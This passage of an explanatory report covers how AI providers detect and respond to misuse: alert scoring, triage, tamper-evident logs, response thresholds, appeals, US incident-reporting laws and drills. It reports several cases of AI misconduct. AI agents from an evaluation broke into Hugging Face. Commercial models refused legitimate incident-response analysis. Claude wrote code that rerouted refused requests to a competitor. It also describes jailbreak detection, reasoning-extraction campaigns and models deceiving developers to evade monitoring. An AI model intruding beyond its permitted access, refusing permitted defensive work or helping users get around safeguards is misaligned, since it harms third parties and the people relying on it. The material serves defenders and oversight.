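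**Adding weak signals.** Some signs of misuse are too common among honest customers to justify an alert by themselves. Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* is a detection rule for servers that run the model-hosting program Ollama. It looks for requests that take more than 30 seconds, on the theory that complicated jailbreaks take longer to process. When a network address makes more than 170 such requests in a ten-minute window, the rule adds a risk event with a score of 20 to the address's record without alerting anyone. An analyst or another rule can then combine that event with other evidence.

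That treatment is sensible because the sign is weak. An address has to keep eight or nine requests running at once to send 170 slow ones in ten minutes, so the rule mainly detects heavy automated use. Splunk warns that long documents, batch jobs and overloaded machines can set it off. The rule is also experimental and off by default, and its automated tests are failing. It labels any address with more than 50 slow requests "critical", but it only considers addresses with more than 170, so every match gets that label.

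Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 is hostile, and a certain sign is 25 times as common among hostile accounts as among honest ones. An account with that sign has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being hostile. An account with three independent signs of the same strength has about a 13.5% chance, because the odds rise by a factor of 25³, or 15,625. Use of a planted key could be one of the signs, since legitimate agents sometimes use planted keys too. But two signs with a common cause, such as slow requests and high volume from the same batch job, should count as little more than one.

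Scores also have to fade, or every long-standing customer will eventually reach the threshold. One way is to update the total each day with

Rₜ = dRₜ₋₁ + sₜ,

where sₜ is the day's new points and d is less than 1. An honest account that picks up two points a day would have 730 after a year if nothing faded. With d at 0.9, its total levels off at 20.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face and carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including a weekend. Several monitoring systems picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority, and nobody connected them in time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

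Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the combination of signals eventually exposed the break-in. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Reviewers should read alerts in order of expected harm, which is the chance that an alert is real multiplied by the severity of the harm. Suppose a provider rates the harm from a biological weapons case at 1,000 and from a spam campaign at 5. An alert with a 2% chance of being a weapons case has an expected harm of 20, while an alert with a 60% chance of being spam has an expected harm of 3. Reviewers should read the weapons alert first, although it is probably false. The ratings are a matter of judgement, so the provider should write them down before the queue fills up.

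**Auditing low scores.** Reviewers who read only alerts never find out what the detectors miss. Randomly sampling all the other conversations would be nearly useless, because only about 14 or 15 of the 10 million are missed attacks. The provider can instead sample the roughly 9,900 conversations a day that the classifier flags and the slower model clears. Between four and five of those are harmful, so reading 50 a day would find about one every six weeks and use a quarter of the team's capacity. It would find none of the ten attacks that the classifier missed, which the provider is more likely to learn about from outside reports or a different kind of detector.

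### How reviewers respond to false alarms

The formula for review capacity assumes that reviewers give the 200th alert of the day as much attention as the first. Axelsson doubted that people work this way. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. He also cited security lore from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

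By that standard, too many of the two-stage system's alerts are false (54%). Full-time reviewers may tolerate more false alerts than a plant operator with other work to do. But Axelsson expected low precision to teach a security officer to ignore alerts even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Keeping the queue within reviewers' capacity may therefore not be enough to keep them paying attention.

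A provider can measure how often reviewers dismiss real alerts by putting known attacks into the queue and counting the dismissals. If reviewers dismiss one real alert in five, they confirm only about 68 of the system's 86 real alerts a day, and overall recall falls from 86% to 68%. At that point, fewer and better alerts might catch more misuse than a more sensitive detector.

### The investigators whose requests were blocked

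False alarms also cause problems for the people whose requests set them off. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading AI models from commercial providers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that the safeguards misclassified the investigators' reverse engineering as an attempt to exploit a system. The attacking agents did not face these refusals.

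Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped staff decode the attackers' hidden messages and list the stolen credentials. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered after decoding the traffic, according to noze. Hugging Face said that the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model in-house avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. It did not say how long the refusals had delayed the work.

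An average false-positive rate can hide this kind of harm. A system that refuses 0.05% of all traffic may refuse most of what an incident responder sends, because the responder's work consists of the material the classifier is meant to detect. Gao found a similar concentration in the agent tests. At the 5% setting, a text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where all its false alarms occurred. Providers should therefore measure false positives separately for groups such as security teams and biology researchers.

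Moving the threshold would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, because an investigator and an attacker can submit the same malicious code and ask the same question about it. Any threshold that blocks one will block the other, so the provider needs to know who is asking. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, that control access to the companies' most capable models for security work. Approval takes time that a company under attack may not have. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

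## What happens after an alert

A reviewer needs more than the flagged text to tell an incident responder from an attacker. The system has to save the evidence when the alert fires, because a day later the account may be gone and the provider may have updated the model.

### What to record

The table shows a useful log entry for an invented alert.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:10 UTC | Matching the event with other logs |
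| Account | Account 5521, its API key and network address | Finding related activity |
| Model version | The exact build that replied | Reproducing the reply, which another version might refuse to give |
| Rule that fired | Malware classifier, version 12, score 0.94, threshold 0.90 | Judging how close the call was, and finding other alerts if the rule is faulty |
| Surrounding context | Earlier messages, the reply and any tool calls | Judging the customer's purpose |

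The software should mask passwords in the saved context so that the log doesn't become a target for theft. Later entries should show who opened the alert, what they decided and why. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* also advises developers to record when staff learned the relevant facts, because a legal deadline may start then.

An intruder, or a dishonest employee, may want to change these entries. Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses to alter or delete old ones until a set date. A hash chain makes tampering visible if somebody gets around that restriction. Each entry Eᵢ gets a value calculated from its own content and the value before it:

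Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ).

As a toy example, turn each entry into a number, add seven times the previous chain value, and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Its number | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags account 5521 | 14 | 14 |
| Reviewer opens the conversation | 52 | 7 × 14 + 52 = 150, so 50 |
| Reviewer suspends the account | 31 | 7 × 50 + 31 = 381, so 81 |

If someone changes the second entry's number to 53, its chain value becomes 51 and the last chain value becomes 88. Deleting that entry instead changes the last value to 29. An auditor who knows that the chain should end in 81 notices either change. Because these values have only two digits, a forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same value, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

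The auditor must get the latest value in the hash chain from somewhere other than the log. An intruder who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every value after it, or cut off the end of the chain, and what remains will look consistent. The owner should therefore send the latest value to a separate system every few minutes. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

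### Choosing a response

The responses differ in how much they cost a customer who has done nothing wrong.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Watch silently | Staff gather evidence while the account works as before | Loss of privacy |
| Ask for verification | The customer has to prove their identity or purpose | Delay, and some honest customers give up |
| Slow or restrict | The account gets a lower limit or loses one function | Worse service for a while |
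| Revoke | A key or session stops working | Interrupted work until the customer gets a new one |
| Ban | The account closes and staff look for linked accounts | No access unless an appeal succeeds |
| Notify others | Victims, other companies or authorities receive the evidence | Suspicion that a later correction may not remove |

Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm to an honest customer if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

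p > C/(C + L).

Suppose replacing a key that may have leaked does 1 unit of harm to an honest customer if the alert is false and prevents 99 units if it is real. Replacing the key is justified if the alert has at least a 1% chance of being real. A one-day restriction that does 1 unit of harm and prevents 9 needs a 10% chance, and a ban that does 30 and prevents 10 needs a 75% chance. In the previous section's example, 46% of the alerts that passed both detectors were real, which would justify an automatic restriction but not an automatic ban with these figures.

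A response that staff can reverse has a lower C, so they need less confidence to use it. More severe harm raises L, but L includes only the harm that the response would prevent. Banning someone who can open a new account the next morning may prevent little harm, however dangerous their plans are.

Some notifications are close to routine because the evidence is clear. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from files that matched known abuse images, which is clearer evidence than is usually available in biology cases.

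### The 2026 biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes one case from the first alert to the attempted shutdown. In May, the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, and the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do it at a military research institute.

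Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and hid the content by using a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider does not store customers' conversations. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. They had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

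Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the affected AI labs and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The scientists still reached Claude through zero-retention partners.

Anthropic describes four other biology cases, in which the classifiers were less decisive.

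- A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on bird flu. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this subject, all of it took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models.
- An account that produced a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour, turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning it cut off all of them.
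- In two cases involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, since its purpose is to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned those accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

Anthropic was able to make the last two bans without settling the customers' intent. It could not reliably tell a painkiller project from a weapons project, but it could establish that the customers were in a country it did not serve. This approach works only when suspicious customers also break a simpler rule, so Anthropic could not have banned a scientist doing the same work in a supported country on these grounds.

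Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions, and wrote that it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, therefore overstates the evidence. Withholding the names protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking the account.

### Watching or blocking

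After the operator of the first platform came back, Anthropic saw developers test the platform with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and count the test as a failure if any of them reached Claude. It also saw research materials that suggested the chikungunya project had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the meantime, Claude helped edit those materials and wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not describe this as deliberate observation, but it illustrates how watching an operator can reveal more about a project while the model continues to assist it.

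Leaving a criminal's access open can do more harm to third parties. In another case in the same report, data thieves stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Blocking has a different disadvantage, because the attacker learns something about the detector from each refusal. One Chinese lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A provider can reveal less by using the same general refusal for many rules and by banning all of an operation's accounts at once.

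The provider can also block the dangerous answer and leave the account open while staff investigate. This seems the best starting point for weapons requests, since the customer gets no help and investigators can still see what else the account does. Watching is safest when the attacker is in a decoy or a copy of the real system. It is hardest to justify when a thief is copying the real weights, because the thief gets more of the file every hour. Staff should decide in advance how long they will watch and what would make them stop.

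### Who may read the conversations

Anthropic's investigators read grant applications, unpublished research plans and progress reports by scientists whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an investigation like this inevitably exposes innocent people's work to strangers.

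A provider can limit the exposure of customer conversations by letting staff open one only when an alert or an approved investigation requires it, and by logging each access. Keeping these logs in the same hash chain can protect customers from employees who might read conversations out of curiosity. The provider can also hide names and contact details until a reviewer needs them.

How long the provider keeps conversations matters as much as who can read them. If it had deleted everything after seven days, investigators responding to an alert in the last week of the bird flu planning would have had only the previous seven days of conversations. But stored conversations can leak, and governments can request them. According to Anthropic's transparency page, official requests may cover the content of conversations as well as account records.

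One compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer than others. In the previous section's example, the first classifier flags about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, so keeping them all for a year would mean storing 3.65 million. Keeping only those that the slower model also flags would reduce that to about 36,500. Deleting a conversation also must not break the log's hash chain. The log can contain a hash of each conversation combined with a random number, and the text and random number can be stored separately. Deleting both then removes the content without changing the chain.

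Some customers don't let the provider retain their conversations, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality or trade secrets. The provider can still run a classifier while the model answers and keep only the verdict. It then knows that a rule fired, but its reviewers can't read the conversation or compare this week's requests with last week's. The chikungunya platform used this gap. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology help requires some data retention, along with checks on who the customer and their institution are. Its 2025 safeguards report describes such checks for customers exempt from its real-time classifiers. Staff examine the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security.

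As CBS News points out, Anthropic could discover the biology cases partly because it runs Claude itself.

### Appeals

Anthropic's current policy allows it to warn customers or to suspend or end their access, and banned users can ask for a review. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

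About 10.6% of the appeals succeeded, overturning 0.37% of all the bans. The share of bans that were wrong is probably between these two figures. Honest customers are probably more likely to appeal than people who run thousands of fake accounts, so 10.6% is likely too high. But 0.37% is likely too low, because some honest customers never appeal and some valid appeals may fail. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so they can't be used to estimate how often its biology or cybersecurity rules ban the wrong person.

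A fair appeal needs a reviewer who did not impose the ban and enough explanation for the customer to respond to the accusation. Giving that explanation conflicts with keeping the detector secret, but a provider can usually name the policy allegedly violated and the approximate date without revealing the detection rule or its threshold.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Both laws cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's reporting duty includes frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as a duty for companies above that threshold.

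The definition is the same in the text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and in the bill that rewrote New York's, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
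- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also evade its developer's or user's control, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

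The table applies the definition to events that a tripwire might detect.

| Event | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No |
| A thief copies the weights and the theft leads to an injury | Yes |
| A classifier blocks a request for help with a weapon | No |
| A weapon made with the model's expert-level help kills 60 people | Yes |
| A rival distils the model through fake accounts | No |
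| A model deceives its developer to disable monitoring in real use, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, even without an injury |

A company could therefore lose its most capable model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty to report it under this definition. The biology cases Anthropic disclosed would not qualify either, unless they led to harm Anthropic has not described. Other laws or contracts may still require notice. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, so a theft could expose a violation of that framework.

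| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
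| Ordinary report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the New York deadline. If a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred at 17:00 on Friday 5 February 2027, it must report to New York by 17:00 on Monday, even if its investigation is far from complete. If it also discovered the incident that Friday, the California deadline is 20 February.

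The 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, but a theft of weights counts as such an incident only after somebody has been hurt. Read literally, neither law requires an urgent warning about a theft that is about to cause its first injury.

California and New York both ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend a report later. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can also report incidents confidentially. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

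### Drills

An owner can test the whole process by setting off tripwires with harmless events. Staff can use a planted key from an approved machine, send a file of random numbers through the connection that the weight alarms monitor, or submit a harmless request wrapped in a known jailbreak from a test account. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would do something similar by running its monitoring classifiers on the systems in its bug bounty programme to see how well the classifiers identified people getting past its defences.

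The people who answer alerts should not know about a drill in advance, but a supervisor has to be able to stop them before they ban a customer or call the police. Storing a hash of the drill plan in the log before the drill prevents anybody from passing off a real intrusion as a drill. Staff should remove drill events from the data they use to train detectors and calculate false alarm rates.

The table gives invented results from four drills. Both times run from the start of the event.

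| Test event | Alert | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted key, Tuesday morning | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Jailbreak on a test account, Wednesday | 1 minute | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Random file sent out, Saturday night | 2 minutes | 7 hours 5 minutes |
| Canary string in a reply, Thursday | None | None |

The detection rate is three out of four, and the median delay before an alert is two minutes. Neither figure includes the response time on Saturday, when the alarm worked almost at once but nobody acted on it for hours. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could have taken nearly a third of a 1 TB file in that time. An automatic block or a weekend rota would therefore help this owner much more than a faster sensor. Ghifiardi's automatic response cut off an attacking client within 303 milliseconds.

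Four drills are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even 17 detections in 20 drills would be consistent with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Missed events should be counted separately, because an average delay leaves them out. An incident should count as contained only when the attacker can no longer continue, and the team should check again a week later. By that measure, Anthropic's bans in May 2026 did not contain the chikungunya platform.

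A drill should also include the decisions that software can't make. National Law Review suggests simulating an incident to test whether staff recognise a possible reporting duty and quickly reach someone with the authority to act. Friday evening would be a good time for the drill, because the 72 hours New York allows for reporting include weekends.
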